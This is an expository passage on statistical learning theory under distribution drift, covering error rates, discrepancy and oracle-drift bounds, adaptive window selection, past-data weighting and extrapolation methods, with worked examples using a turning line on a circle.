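The difference comes from how many examples it takes to reject a bad predictor. When a perfect predictor exists, one with error ε gives itself away by making mistakes that the perfect one doesn't, and about d/ε examples are enough. When every predictor makes mistakes, the learner has to distinguish between error rates such as 0.30 and 0.31, which takes about d/ε² examples. With m examples, the sampling error is therefore about d/m in the first case and √(d/m) in the second. Setting each equal to the drift error mΔ gives the two rates:

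- d/m = mΔ gives m = √(d/Δ) and an error of √(dΔ).
- √(d/m) = mΔ gives m = (d/Δ²)^(1/3) and an error of (dΔ)^(1/3).

A variation on the truck example shows why the cube root is unavoidable. Suppose the labels on each of n roads start as fair coin flips and slowly become biased towards wet or dry, by Δ per step. After t steps the bias is tΔ, and the learner has seen about t/n examples from each road. Detecting a bias of b takes about 1/b² flips, so the learner can't tell which way a road is biased until t is about (n/Δ²)^(1/3). By then the bias has reached about (nΔ)^(1/3), and a wrong guess leads to an error of that order.

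This example needs labels that are close to fair coin flips. In *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) show that the square-root rate holds again without such labels. They assume that a target in H determines the correct label and that noise flips it with a probability that may vary by input but is at most η < 1/2. The best achievable excess error is then of order √(dΔ/(1 − 2η)), up to logarithmic factors.

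| What drifts | Best predictor in H | Error, up to constants and logarithms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| target function | perfect | √(dΔ) | Helmbold and Long |
| inputs | perfect | √(dΔ) | Barve and Long |
| whole domain | wrong only because of noise, at a rate below one half | √(dΔ) above the best | Ma and colleagues |
| whole domain | any | (dΔ)^(1/3) above the best | Barve and Long |

*Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* covers the case where the inputs and a perfect target drift at the same time. This 1998 report gives an algorithm whose error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

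These rates do not account for computing time. Finding the predictor with the fewest disagreements can take time exponential in the size of the problem. For halfspaces without noise, Helmbold and Long give an efficient algorithm with an error of order d√Δ, up to logarithms. Hanneke and colleagues reach roughly √(dΔ) efficiently when the inputs are uniform on a sphere. With noisy labels, Ma and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for halfspaces whose inputs all keep a minimum distance from the boundary. Its error is at most η plus a term that grows as Δ^(1/3). They also show that, if a standard conjecture about computational hardness holds, no efficient algorithm can improve on this dependence on Δ. At Δ = 10⁻⁶, Δ^(1/3) is 0.01 and √Δ is 0.001, so restricting the learner to efficient algorithms could make the part of the error due to drift ten times larger.

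### From past losses to a future domain

The older bounds measure drift by total variation. Mohri and Muñoz Medina instead use the discrepancy, which measures only changes in the risk of predictors in H. Their proof also shows how to repair the standard single-domain argument, which fails when the future domain differs from the past.

The learner has one example from each of the domains D₁, …, D_T and wants a hypothesis h in H with low risk R_{T+1}(h) on D_{T+1}. Losses lie between 0 and M. Let R̂(h) be the average loss of h on the T examples, and let G be the largest value of R_{T+1}(h) − R̂(h) over all h in H. The aim is to show that G is small.

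First, as in the proof for a single domain, G stays close to its average. Replacing one example changes G by at most M/T, so by a standard inequality G exceeds its average by more than M√(ln(1/δ)/(2T)) with probability at most δ. The examples must be independent, but they may come from different domains.

Next, the proof adds and subtracts the average risk over the past domains, R̄(h) = (1/T) Σ R_t(h):

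R_{T+1}(h) − R̂(h) = [ R_{T+1}(h) − R̄(h) ] + [ R̄(h) − R̂(h) ]

The first bracket measures only the effect of drift. It is the average of the differences R_{T+1}(h) − R_t(h), each of which is at most the discrepancy between D_t and D_{T+1}.

The second bracket contains only sampling error. The proof uses the swapping argument again, with a hypothetical second sample whose t-th example comes from D_t. The two t-th examples can be swapped because both come from D_t, even though D_t differs from the other domains. As before, this leads to the Rademacher complexity.

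Together, these steps show that with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R_{T+1}(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2 Rad(T) + (1/T) Σ disc(D_t, D_{T+1}) + M √( ln(1/δ) / 2T )

The bound's terms are the average past loss, the complexity of the class, the average discrepancy between the past domains and the future one, and an allowance for an unlucky sample. Without drift, the discrepancies are zero and the bound reduces to the standard one. With drift, more data still shrink the complexity term and the allowance, but adding older examples usually increases the average discrepancy.

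If all the past domains are equal and only the next one differs, the discrepancy term can't be smaller, because by definition the risk of some predictor in H changes by that amount or arbitrarily close to it. The bound can still be much tighter than one based on total variation. In one example from Mohri and Muñoz Medina, the inputs of the two domains barely overlap, but the discrepancy is zero.

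For ERM, the proof applies the same reasoning twice, once to the predictor that ERM picks and once to the best predictor for D_{T+1}. Since ERM's choice has the lower average loss on the data, its excess risk is at most the sum of the two gaps. This doubles each term:

excess risk ≤ 4 Rad(T) + (2/T) Σ disc(D_t, D_{T+1}) + 2M √( ln(2/δ) / 2T )

### How much of the past to use

Suppose now that the discrepancy between consecutive domains is at most Δ, and that ERM uses only the last m examples. These come from domains that are 1, 2, …, m steps before the target, so their discrepancies to it are at most Δ, 2Δ, …, mΔ. The average of these is (m + 1)Δ/2, and doubling it gives a drift term of (m + 1)Δ. The other two terms are both of order √(d/m) for a fixed δ. With the constants set to one, the bound on the excess risk is

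B(m) = √(d/m) + (m + 1)Δ

The derivative of B is zero when √d / (2 m^(3/2)) = Δ, so the best window and the resulting bound are

m = ( d / 4Δ² )^(1/3)

B = 1.89 (dΔ)^(1/3) + Δ

Barve and Long proved that this rate is the best possible. For d = 10 and Δ = 10⁻⁶, the best window has about 13,600 examples.

| Window m | Sampling term √(d/m) | Drift term (m + 1)Δ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.0001 | 0.316 |
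| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 13,600 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 1.003 |

Using a million examples gives a useless bound here, although an analysis that assumes no drift would put the excess risk at 0.003. The exact window size matters less, since halving or doubling the best window raises the bound only from 0.041 to about 0.046.

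At Δ = 10⁻³, the best window has only about 136 examples and the bound is 0.41. This drift is a thousand times faster than at Δ = 10⁻⁶, and the bound is ten times larger. The bound scales with the cube root of Δ, so halving it requires drift eight times slower. With d = 10, the bound is below one half only if Δ is below about 0.0018.

More data per time step has the same effect as slower drift. If each domain supplies n examples and the learner uses the last s domains, the bound becomes √(d/(ns)) + (s + 1)Δ. With d = 10, Δ = 10⁻³ and 1,000 examples per domain, the best choice is about 14 domains, which gives a bound of 0.042, compared with 0.41 for one example per domain. However many examples each domain supplies, the drift term never falls below 2Δ, because the learner must use at least one domain.

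A window weights all recent examples equally and ignores older ones. Mohri and Muñoz Medina also propose a smoother scheme. An online algorithm produces a new predictor after each example, and their method averages these predictors, giving less weight to those from domains with a larger discrepancy to the target. In 50 simulated runs of a regression problem in which the inputs and the target both drifted, the method had a lower error than a plain average of all the predictors or of the last 100. But it used the true discrepancies, which a learner normally has to estimate. Calculating the best window likewise assumes the learner knows Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, call this kind of assumption unrealistic and give an algorithm that works without it.

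### Further into the future

So far the target has been the next domain. Suppose instead that it lies K steps ahead, at D_{T+K}. The last m examples are then K, K + 1, …, K + m − 1 steps away from it. Their average distance is K + (m − 1)/2 steps, and doubling gives

B(m, K) = √(d/m) + (m + 2K − 1)Δ

For K = 1, this is the earlier formula. Each further step adds 2Δ regardless of the window size m, so the best m stays the same and the bound grows linearly in K.

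With d = 10 and Δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.041 for the next domain, 0.061 at 10,000 steps and 0.24 at 100,000 steps. It reaches one half after about 230,000 steps, or a little over five months if one example arrives per minute. With Δ = 10⁻³, the bound starts at 0.41 and reaches one half after 47 steps. If the learner uses one predictor for all K target domains, as a frozen model does, the drift term in the average bound over those domains is (m + K)Δ.

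All of these bounds compare the learner with the best predictor in H for the target domain. If later domains are also harder, for example because their labels are noisier, the total error can grow faster than the excess error.

The straight line comes from the triangle inequality, which adds up the steps as if each one led further away from the past. This is accurate for steady drift in one direction, but if the direction is random, much of the movement cancels out. After 100 steps, a line that turns left or right with equal probability at each step is typically only about 10 steps from where it started. The bound is therefore closest to the truth when the drift is steady, which is also when a learner could do better by extrapolating.

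### The turning line at two speeds

The turning line is a good test of these rates because its VC dimension is only 2 and its drift rate is known exactly. The drift rate is 1/180 when the line turns 1 degree per step and 0.1 when it turns 18 degrees. One labelled point arrives per step.

Kuh, Petsche and Rivest analysed this class in *Incrementally Learning Time-varying Half-planes*. They studied *conservative* learners, which change their predictor only after a mistake and so never anticipate the line's next turn. Their benchmark was a hypothetical conservative learner that finds the exact line each time it makes a mistake. No conservative learner can do better in the worst case.

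For a steady turn, this ideal learner's error is Δ one step after a correction, then 2Δ, then 3Δ, and so on until the next mistake. At 1 degree per step, mistakes are about 16.5 steps apart on average, so the mistake rate is 0.06. At 18 degrees per step, they are 3.7 steps apart on average and the rate is 0.27. For small Δ, the rate is close to √(2Δ/π), the same square-root law as in the general theory.

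| Quantity | 1 degree per step | 18 degrees per step |
|---|---|---|
| √(dΔ), for a perfect but moving target | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| (dΔ)^(1/3), for any drifting domain | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Best window in the discrepancy bound | 25 examples | 4 examples |
| Discrepancy bound for that window | 0.43 | 1.2 |
| Mistake rate of the ideal conservative learner | 0.06 | 0.27 |

The first four rows set all constants to one, so they show how the rates scale, not the actual errors. Even so, at 18 degrees per step the discrepancy bound is vacuous, and the more favourable square-root rate is barely better than guessing. At that speed, the line that labelled the oldest of the last four points is 72 degrees away from the line that will label the next point. At 1 degree per step, the discrepancy bound for the next domain is below one half, but it grows by 0.011 with each further step ahead and exceeds one half after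 seven more. Lowering the bound to 0.1 for the next domain would require the line to turn by at most 1/75 of a degree per step, so a full circle would take at least 27,000 steps.

Kuh and colleagues also analysed a simple, easy-to-build learner that, after a mistake, turns its line just far enough to reach the misclassified point. Its mistake rate is at most √(πΔ/2) plus a smaller term, and the leading term is 0.09 at 1 degree per step. In their simulations of a million steps with slow drift, this learner made about 1.6 times as many mistakes as the ideal one when the true line always turned away from the learner's current guess. When the true line instead turned in a random direction at each step, the ideal learner's mistake rate was only about 0.6 Δ^(2/3), or 0.02 at 1 degree.

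### Tracking the best predictor

The discrepancy is the largest change in risk over all predictors in H, including bad ones the learner would never choose. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, argue that it therefore often overstates the harm from drift. Old data are harmful only if they favour a predictor that is no longer good.

Let h_past be the predictor in H with the lowest average risk over the past domains, for whatever weights the learner gives them, and let h_new be the best predictor in H for the new domain. Brock and Nagler define the *oracle drift* as

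R_new(h_past) − R_new(h_new)

An oracle here is a predictor that one could choose only with perfect knowledge of the distributions. The learner's excess risk over the best possible predictor is the sum of three parts: the error from estimating h_past with finite data, the oracle drift, and the gap between the best predictor in the class H and the best possible predictor. The oracle drift is at most twice the discrepancy between the weighted past and the new domain, and it can be much smaller.

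Suppose the line on the circle stays fixed, but the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 30%. The risk of the true line rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so the discrepancy is 0.2 and, according to the bound, the learner should discard old data. But the same line is best throughout. The oracle drift is zero, and old examples still help to locate the line.

Brock and Nagler prove results of this kind for linear regression with squared-error loss, assuming that the true relation is linear. If only the amount of noise changes, the discrepancy equals the difference between the weighted past noise variance and the present one, but the oracle drift is zero. The oracle drift is also zero if the spread of the inputs changes while the coefficients stay the same. In both cases, the learner can use all n past examples and reach an excess risk of order p/n, where p is the number of coefficients, just as it could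 without drift. If the true relation were curved, a change in the inputs could move the best straight line and make the oracle drift nonzero.

Simpler repairs to the discrepancy don't achieve the same thing. One is to compare only predictors that did well in the past, but a rise in noise affects those predictors too. Subtracting each domain's lowest risk before comparing removes the effect of noise, but the discrepancy still changes with the spread of the inputs.

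The oracle drift can also be much smaller than the discrepancy when the best predictor does move, because squared loss is flat near its minimum. Suppose we use a constant between −1 and 1 to predict a quantity whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1. The old best prediction, 0, now has an excess risk of 0.1², or 0.01. The discrepancy is 0.21, because for the prediction −1 the squared distance from the mean rises from 1 to 1.21. If the mean moves by only 0.01, the excess risk is 0.0001 and the discrepancy is about 0.02.

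This changes how much of the past the learner should use. Brock and Nagler consider weights that decay exponentially with age, with an effective window of s examples. If the coefficients and the spread of the inputs change by at most about κ per step, the two approaches give, up to constants and logarithms,

p/s + κ²s² with the oracle drift

p/s + κs with the discrepancy

For p = 10 and κ = 10⁻⁶, balancing the two terms in each sum gives a window of about 21,500 examples and a bound of 0.0009 with the oracle drift, compared with about 3,200 examples and a bound of 0.0063 with the discrepancy. A learner that uses the discrepancy to choose its window therefore discards most of the useful data. The oracle drift loses its advantage when drift is so fast that κs exceeds 1, because squaring then makes the drift term larger.

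These faster rates don't contradict the earlier lower bounds, which concern worst-case classification error. The faster rates rely on the squared loss being flat at its minimum, whereas the turning line's error grows in proportion to the angle. With a window of m examples, the line at the middle of the window has the lowest average error, so the oracle drift is (m + 1)Δ/2, half of the drift term in the discrepancy bound. At 1 degree per step, using this smaller term lengthens the best window from 25 examples to 40 and lowers the bound from 0.43 to 0.34.

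## What if the speed of the drift is unknown?

The best window in the discrepancy bound, (d/4Δ²)^(1/3) examples, depends on the drift rate Δ, which is rarely known, and a bad guess can make the bound much looser. In the earlier example with d = 10 and a true drift rate of 10⁻⁶, the best window of about 13,600 examples gave a bound of 0.041. Assuming Δ = 10⁻⁴ shrinks the window to about 630 examples and raises the bound to 0.13. Assuming Δ = 10⁻⁸ expands the window to about 292,000 examples and raises the bound to 0.30.

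Even a correct Δ may be of little use, because it has to cover the largest step. If a domain stays the same for years except for one day when every label flips, Δ is 1 and the formula gives a window of about one example. Mazzetto and Upfal describe the opposite case, where Δ is set above zero but no drift occurs. The learner still uses a short window, and its error bound stays at (dΔ)^(1/3) however much data it collects.

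A learner that gets only one example per time step can't directly measure the drift before choosing how much past data to use. Adaptive methods instead compare older data with recent data, and lengthen the window for as long as the two agree.

### A budget of mistakes

Hanneke and colleagues gave such a method in 2015 for the case where some predictor in H is always perfect. Without drift, the present target function makes no mistakes on past examples. With slow drift it makes a few, and their number grows as one looks further back. The learner therefore takes the longest recent window on which some predictor makes few mistakes. On the last m examples, "few" means fewer than

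K ( d ln(m/d) + ln(1/δ) )

where K is a constant and each logarithm counts as at least 1. The same predictor must also stay within the allowance on every shorter recent window, so that it can't do well on old examples at the expense of new ones. Among the predictors that qualify, the learner picks the one whose mistakes, as a share of the allowance, have the lowest peak.

Let Δ_j be the most that the target can change between steps j − 1 and j. These rates may differ from step to step, and the learner knows none of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on the next example, at time T+1, is at most a constant times

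min over m of [ (1/m) Σᵢ (Δ_{i+1} + … + Δ_{T+1}) + (d ln(m/d) + ln(1/δ)) / m ]

where i runs over the last m steps. The first term is the average amount of drift since each example in the window, and the second is the sampling error. The learner does about as well as if it had known every Δ_j and picked the best window. If all the rates equal Δ, this gives an error of order √(dΔ log(1/Δ)), and it also covers histories with occasional large jumps.

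The proof compares the learner's predictor with f, the target at time T+1. Let m* be the length of the longest window on which f stays within the allowance. Because f belongs to H, the learner's window is at least this long, so its predictor also makes few mistakes on the last m* examples. Whenever the two functions differ on an example, one of them is wrong, so the number of these examples on which they differ is at most twice the allowance. Since H has a finite VC dimension, they also differ on only a small share of all inputs, of order (d ln(m*/d) + ln(1/δ))/m*. Finally, m* is nearly the best window length because f exceeds its allowance only once drift has changed about as many labels as the allowance permits.

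The method needs noise-free labels. If 10% of labels are wrong, even the best predictor makes about m/10 mistakes on m examples, while the allowance grows only logarithmically in m. With K = 1, d = 2 and δ = 0.05, the window would stop growing at about 110 examples, even if the domain had never changed.

### Doubling the window

The algorithm that Mazzetto and Upfal published in 2023 doesn't need a perfect predictor. It aims at the present domain D_T, from which the learner has a single example. It starts with r = 1 and computes

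gap(r) = max over h in H of | average loss of h on the last r examples − average loss of h on the last 2r |

If the gap is at most 4S(r), the algorithm doubles r and repeats the test. If the gap is larger, or too few examples remain, it stops and the learner applies ERM to the last r examples. S(r) is an upper limit on the sampling error, with terms of order √(d/r), √(ln(1/δ)/r) and √(ln ln r / r). The last term accounts for checking many window sizes.

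Their theorem for yes/no classifiers states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk on D_T is at most a constant times

min over r of [ √(d/r) + max disc(D_t, D_T) + √( ln(ln(r+1)/δ) / r ) ]

where the maximum runs over the last r domains. Apart from the double logarithm, a learner that knew all these discrepancies could not choose a window with a better bound of this form.

To prove this, Mazzetto and Upfal assume that the sampling error stays below S(r) for every window size the algorithm tries, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. They then follow an inflated error bound,

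U(r) = 21 S(r) + drift error of the last r examples

where the drift error is the discrepancy between D_T and the average of the last r domains. Suppose the test passes. The two measured averages differ by at most 4S(r), so the true ones differ by at most about 5.7 S(r) once one allows for sampling error in both. The drift error can therefore grow by no more than that. Doubling the window also shrinks the term 21 S(r) by about 6 S(r), which more than makes up for it, so U does not increase.

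If the test fails, the true averages differ by more than 2S(r). By the triangle inequality, at least one of the last 2r domains is then more than S(r) away from D_T. Any window of 2r or more examples includes that domain, so the bound for that window is above S(r), and the learner loses at most a constant factor by stopping.

When each step changes the domain by at most Δ, the algorithm achieves the usual excess risk of order (dΔ)^(1/3) without knowing Δ. When there is no drift, its excess risk falls as √(d/T), up to the double logarithm. It also does better when drift cancels out. In one of Mazzetto and Upfal's examples, the labels on two small intervals flip back and forth, so every step changes the domain by Δ but no past domain is further than Δ from the present one. The bound is then of order Δ + √(d/T), whereas a window chosen from Δ guarantees only Δ^(1/3), which is 0.01 when Δ = 10⁻⁶.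 They also prove a matching lower bound. For any algorithm, some sequence of domains with the same limits on drift gives an excess risk of order min over r of [√(d/r) + max disc], with probability at least 1/8.

### One jump, 300 steps ago

Suppose the labels have no noise, and the line on the circle stayed still for 1,700 steps, jumped by 90 degrees, and has not moved in the 300 steps since. ERM on all 2,000 examples would pick the old line, which is now wrong on half of all inputs.

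For the doubling algorithm, take a threshold of 2/√r. This is an illustrative value, much lower than the one in the proof.

| Window r | Examples from before the jump among the last 2r | Typical gap | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 16 | none | at most 0.5 | 0.5 or more | double |
| 32 | none | 0.1 | 0.35 | double |
| 64 | none | 0.07 | 0.25 | double |
| 128 | none | 0.05 | 0.18 | double |
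| 256 | 212 | 0.21 | 0.125 | stop |

The present line, for example, produces the gap at r = 256 because it is right on all of the last 256 examples but wrong on about half of the 212 old ones. The algorithm returns a window of 256, close to the ideal 300. If the learner then picks the middle of the lines that fit all 256 examples, its average error is about 0.002. The mistake-counting method of Hanneke and colleagues, with K = 1 and δ = 0.05, would reach about 26 examples past the jump and use a window of about 326.

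Neither method detects a jump immediately. With the same threshold, the doubling test usually misses this one for roughly the first 90 steps, and the learner keeps using the old line. It can also miss small jumps altogether. If the line had turned by only 10 degrees, the gap would have stayed far below the threshold, and the learner would have kept the old line with an error of 0.056. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since √(d/r) is 0.08 even for a window of 300.

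With the constants from the proofs, neither method could have detected even the 90-degree jump. The gap is at most one half, but for δ = 0.05 and standard constants, the threshold 4S(r) stays above one half until r is over 800. The constant K in the proof by Hanneke and colleagues is at least 145, so for this class their rule can't reject a window of fewer than about 2,500 examples, even if every predictor were wrong on all of them. Using either method on a few hundred or thousand examples requires tuning the threshold, and the formal guarantee then no longer applies.

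### What the doubling algorithm needs

The learner has to compute the gap, which is a maximum over the whole class. For yes/no classifiers, Mazzetto and Upfal reduce this to ERM, if H contains the opposite of each of its predictors. The learner takes the last 2r examples, reverses the labels of the newer half and finds the predictor that makes the fewest errors on the result. If its error rate there is e, the gap is ½ − e. When the two halves agree, no predictor can fit both the older half and the reversed newer half, so e is close to ½ and the gap is close to zero.

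ERM is intractable for many classes. Approximating the gap to within a factor α is enough, but this worsens the guarantee by a factor of order α². Ma and colleagues note that the methods that adapt to an unknown Δ all rely on ERM and so are not computationally efficient in general. Their own efficient algorithm for noisy halfspaces takes Δ as an input and uses it to set the number of training examples.

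The 2023 algorithm also needs to know in advance how fast the sampling error shrinks. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) presents an algorithm that estimates this error from the data. For example, a learner might estimate which items an online shop's customers are buying now. The 2023 algorithm would need to know the number of possible items k, which could not change, and would put the sampling error at √(k/r). If the shop lists 10,000 items but sales are spread evenly over only 100, the error is √(100/r), ten times smaller, so the newer algorithm can detect drift sooner and use a shorter window.

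A further assumption is that the examples are independent. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, replace this with the weaker condition that dependence between examples fades as they get further apart in time, as it might in weather or financial data. Their bound on the sampling error holds for a family of weightings of the past at once, so a learner can choose its weights from that family after looking at the data, for example by testing which ones would have worked best so far.

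Finally, the doubling test reacts even to harmless changes in risk, a weakness that Brock and Nagler criticised in the discrepancy. When label noise rises from 10% to 30%, the gap can reach 0.1. This exceeds a threshold of 2/√r once r is above 400, so it can stop the algorithm.

Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, avoid this problem by comparing only fitted predictors. For each window, their method fits a predictor and compares it with the predictor from every shorter window, using the shorter window's data. It then picks the longest window whose predictor is never significantly worse. A rise in noise affects both predictors about equally, so it largely cancels out. In a test that used New York City emergency department visits to decide how many nurses to schedule each week, the method cut costs by 3% to 64% relative to several alternatives.

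### Wavelets instead of a window

A window either includes an old example or excludes it. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses wavelets to combine information from several time scales. In the simplest version, the Haar transform, the learner rewrites a sequence of noisy measurements as an overall average plus the differences between neighbouring blocks of 1, 2, 4 and more steps. It shrinks every difference by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero, since they are probably noise. Then it reverses the transform and reads off the latest value.

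To learn a classifier, one applies this method to each predictor's sequence of losses and picks the predictor with the lowest estimated present loss. For n examples, the excess risk is at most of order √(d log n / n) plus the best trade-off between √(d/r) and the discrepancy, multiplied by a factor of about log n. The bound has this extra factor, but the learner solves only one ERM problem, whereas the doubling algorithm solves about log n of them.

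Other wavelets can follow smooth trends as well as flat stretches. Baby and colleagues simulated 500 noisy measurements of a signal that oscillates smoothly at a changing speed. At the lowest noise level, the mean squared error was 0.51 for Mazzetto and Upfal's doubling algorithm, 0.07 for Haar wavelets and 0.007 for smoother wavelets. The doubling algorithm's error was almost the same at all five noise levels, as one would expect if its theoretical threshold hardly ever stopped the doubling. However, on a signal that jumped at random between two values, with the noise level unknown, Haar wavelets did worse than the doubling algorithm at every noise level.

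### How to weight past datasets

A window that stops exactly at the last jump isn't always best either. Brock and Nagler analyse regression with squared loss after a single break. If a steps have passed since the break, a window of s examples, with s at least a, has an excess risk of order

c/s + q (1 − a/s)²

for linear models, where c measures the complexity of the model and q is the squared distance between the old and new best predictors. Take c = 10 and a = 300. Stopping at the break gives 0.033. If q = 0.1, a window of about 355 is slightly better, at 0.031. If q = 0.01, the learner should use its whole history, because the bound then approaches 0.01 as the history grows. A small bias from old data costs less than the noise it removes.

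Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, derive the best weights for K past datasets when the target is the next domain, D_{T+1}. They assume that many small, unpredictable changes add up to a random shift in each period: every small region of the data space has its probability multiplied by a random factor W_t. For weights β₁, …, β_K that sum to 1, with β₁ on the latest dataset, the expected excess risk is in the limit proportional to

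E [ (W_{T+1} − Σ β_k W_{T+1−k})² ] + Σ β_k² r_k

The first term measures how well the weighted past predicts the next shift. The second is sampling error, where r_k is larger for smaller datasets. Three common practices are special cases. If sampling error dominates, the learner should pool all the data equally. If the shifts dominate and each depends only on the one before, with correlation φ, most of the weight goes to the latest dataset. For φ = 0.8 and K = 10, the latest dataset gets a weight of about 0.82 and each of the others gets about 0.02. A slightly richer model of the shifts gives weights that decay exponentially with age.

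The learner can estimate the weights from its history. It computes the averages of chosen quantities in each period, then finds the weights that best predict each period's averages from those of the previous K periods. This requires the shifts to be *stationary*, meaning that every period, including the next one, relates to the periods before it in the same way.

### Guarantees summed over time

Huang and Wang measure success by the total excess risk over N steps, also called *dynamic regret*. At every step the learner commits to a predictor, then sees B new examples. Their bound depends on J, the smallest number of segments into which one can divide the history so that, within each, the best predictor moves by no more than the sampling error. When the loss curves upwards around its minimum, as in well-behaved linear regression with d coefficients, the total excess risk is at most of order

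J (d/B + 1)

up to logarithms, and the learner doesn't need to know J. With five segments in 10,000 steps and d = B, this is an average of about 0.001 per step. Small movements back and forth don't add segments. If the best predictor alternates between two values 1/√N apart, it travels a total distance of about √N, but J is still 1.

Srikanth and Aggarwal (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching under Distribution Drift*, extend this kind of result to generative models. In flow matching, a network learns a velocity field that gradually moves random noise until it has the distribution of the training data. Here that distribution drifts, and the learner must deploy a network in each round before the round's data arrive. Their method keeps several networks trained on stretches of data with different starting points, retrains each one whenever its data double, and chooses among them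 at random, favouring those that have done well. If V is the total distance that the data distribution moves over T rounds and N the number of rounds in which it moves at all, the total excess risk is at most of order

min { N + 1, 1 + T^(1/3) V^(2/3) }

up to logarithms and the costs of approximating and fitting the velocity field. The distance here is the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move. V and N are *drift budgets*, which appear only in the analysis and which the learner doesn't need to know. Srikanth and Aggarwal also show that no method can improve on this dependence on T and the budgets by more than logarithmic factors. If the distribution moves by 0.001 per round, the average excess risk is of order 0.001^(2/3), or 0.01, however long the process runs.

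A bound on the total only weakly constrains any particular round. If the distribution jumps once in 10,000 rounds, the average can be tiny even if the learner does very badly in the round right after the jump.

### From the present domain to the next

The theorem of Mazzetto and Upfal concerns D_T, as do the wavelet bounds. To say anything about D_{T+1}, one has to add another step:

excess risk on D_{T+1} ≤ excess risk on D_T + 2 disc(D_T, D_{T+1})

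Data up to time T can't determine the size of the last term, as with the two worlds that share a past. If the line in the jump example turned by another 90 degrees at time T+1, the guarantee for D_T would still hold, but the classifier's error would rise from about 0.002 to about 0.5.

| Work | Guarantee, up to constants and logarithms | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hanneke and colleagues | average drift in the window + d/m, for the best m | the next domain, with the unseen step Δ_{T+1} in the bound |
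| Mazzetto and Upfal | largest discrepancy in the window + √(d/r), for the best r | the present domain |
| Baby and colleagues | the same, with an extra factor of log n | the present domain |
| Jeong and colleagues | prediction error for the next shift + sampling error, in the limit | the next domain, if the shifts are stationary |
| Huang and Wang | J(d/B + 1) in total | all N steps together |
| Srikanth and Aggarwal | the smaller of N + 1 and 1 + T^(1/3) V^(2/3), in total | all T rounds together |

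The bound of Hanneke and colleagues applies to the next example, but it contains Δ_{T+1} at full weight for every choice of m. The learner can run the algorithm without knowing Δ_{T+1}, but computing the error bound requires assuming a value for it. Similarly, the bounds on total excess risk hold for any future because every change that occurs adds to J, V or N and so raises the bound.

Adaptive methods do not need to know how fast the domain drifted in the past, but they still need an assumption about how it will drift next. Brock and Nagler point out that some authors assume a negligible discrepancy between the recent past and the near future. If each of the next K steps changes the domain by at most Δ, the excess risk K steps ahead is at most 2KΔ higher than on D_T, just as with a fixed window.

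Adapting the window also doesn't let a learner anticipate a steady trend. When the line turns 1 degree per step, the best fit to the last 16 examples is about 8.5 degrees behind the next line. At 18 degrees per step, the doubling test with threshold 2/√r would almost never fail. Over several full turns, every line through the centre is wrong on about half of the examples, so the averages for r and 2r agree however far back the learner looks. The learner ends up training on its whole history and predicts no better than chance, even though the line turns at a constant rate.

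## What if drift is fast but follows a stable rule?

When the line on the circle turns 18 degrees per step, the discrepancy bound exceeds 1 and an adaptive window almost never stops growing. But the line's next position is easy to predict after watching a few steps. Some guarantees rely on this regularity instead of slow drift, and allow large steps as long as the same rule, called a *mechanism*, turns each domain into the next.

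### When only a few histories are possible

*Learning changing concepts by exploiting the structure of change*, by Bartlett, Ben-David and Kulkarni, is an early form of the idea in which the learner estimates the whole sequence of target functions. The learner receives a series of random examples, each labelled by the target function at that moment, and must estimate the sequence accurately. The paper considers targets that change rarely but arbitrarily, targets that change by a small amount on average, and targets that take a slow walk on a graph whose nodes are functions.

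An extreme version of the graph shows why structure can matter more than speed. In this version, the line on the circle has twenty possible positions, 18 degrees apart, with a single arrow from each position to the next. The starting position determines the whole sequence, so there are only twenty possible sequences, no matter how many steps have passed. Assume the learner knows the graph and gets one noise-free example per step. A wrong sequence whose line is always 18 degrees from the true one mislabels each example with probability 0.1, so it fits all of the first 50 examples with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. There are two such sequences, one on each side of the true one, and the other wrong sequences are even less likely to fit. After 50 steps, the learner therefore knows the line's present and future positions with about 99% probability. On the same data, the doubling window does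 no better than chance.

In this example the learner knows the rule from the start. Usually it also has to learn the rule from the data.

### Extrapolating a distribution

*Predicting the Future Behavior of a Time-Varying Probability Distribution* (Lampert, 2014) represents each domain as a vector and fits a linear rule that maps each vector to the next.

1. A *kernel* measures the similarity of two examples as the inner product of their feature vectors. The average feature vector of the examples from domain t is its *kernel mean embedding*, μ̂_t. With a Gaussian kernel, different distributions always have different exact embeddings, so the representation loses no information. With n examples, the error in μ̂_t is of order 1/√n.
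2. The learner looks for a linear operator A that takes each embedding to its successor. It minimises Σ ‖μ̂_{t+1} − Aμ̂_t‖² plus a penalty on the size of A. This is *vector-valued regression*, in which both the input and the output are vectors.
3. Applying A to the last embedding gives the prediction μ̃_{T+1} = Aμ̂_T. This always equals a weighted sum β₂μ̂₂ + … + β_Tμ̂_T, and the learner can compute the weights from kernel values alone.
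4. The learner trains a classifier on the old examples with these weights. Alternatively, it creates a new sample by *herding*, which picks points one at a time so that their average embedding approaches the prediction.

The weights can be negative, so the prediction isn't limited to mixtures of past domains. Take fifteen source domains from the circle at 18 degrees per step. Domains ten steps apart have opposite labels, so D₅ and D₁₅ add up to uniform inputs with both labels equally likely. D₆ and D₁₆ add up to the same thing, and therefore

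D₁₆ = D₁₅ + D₅ − D₆

With exact embeddings and a negligible penalty, Lampert's regression makes exactly this prediction.

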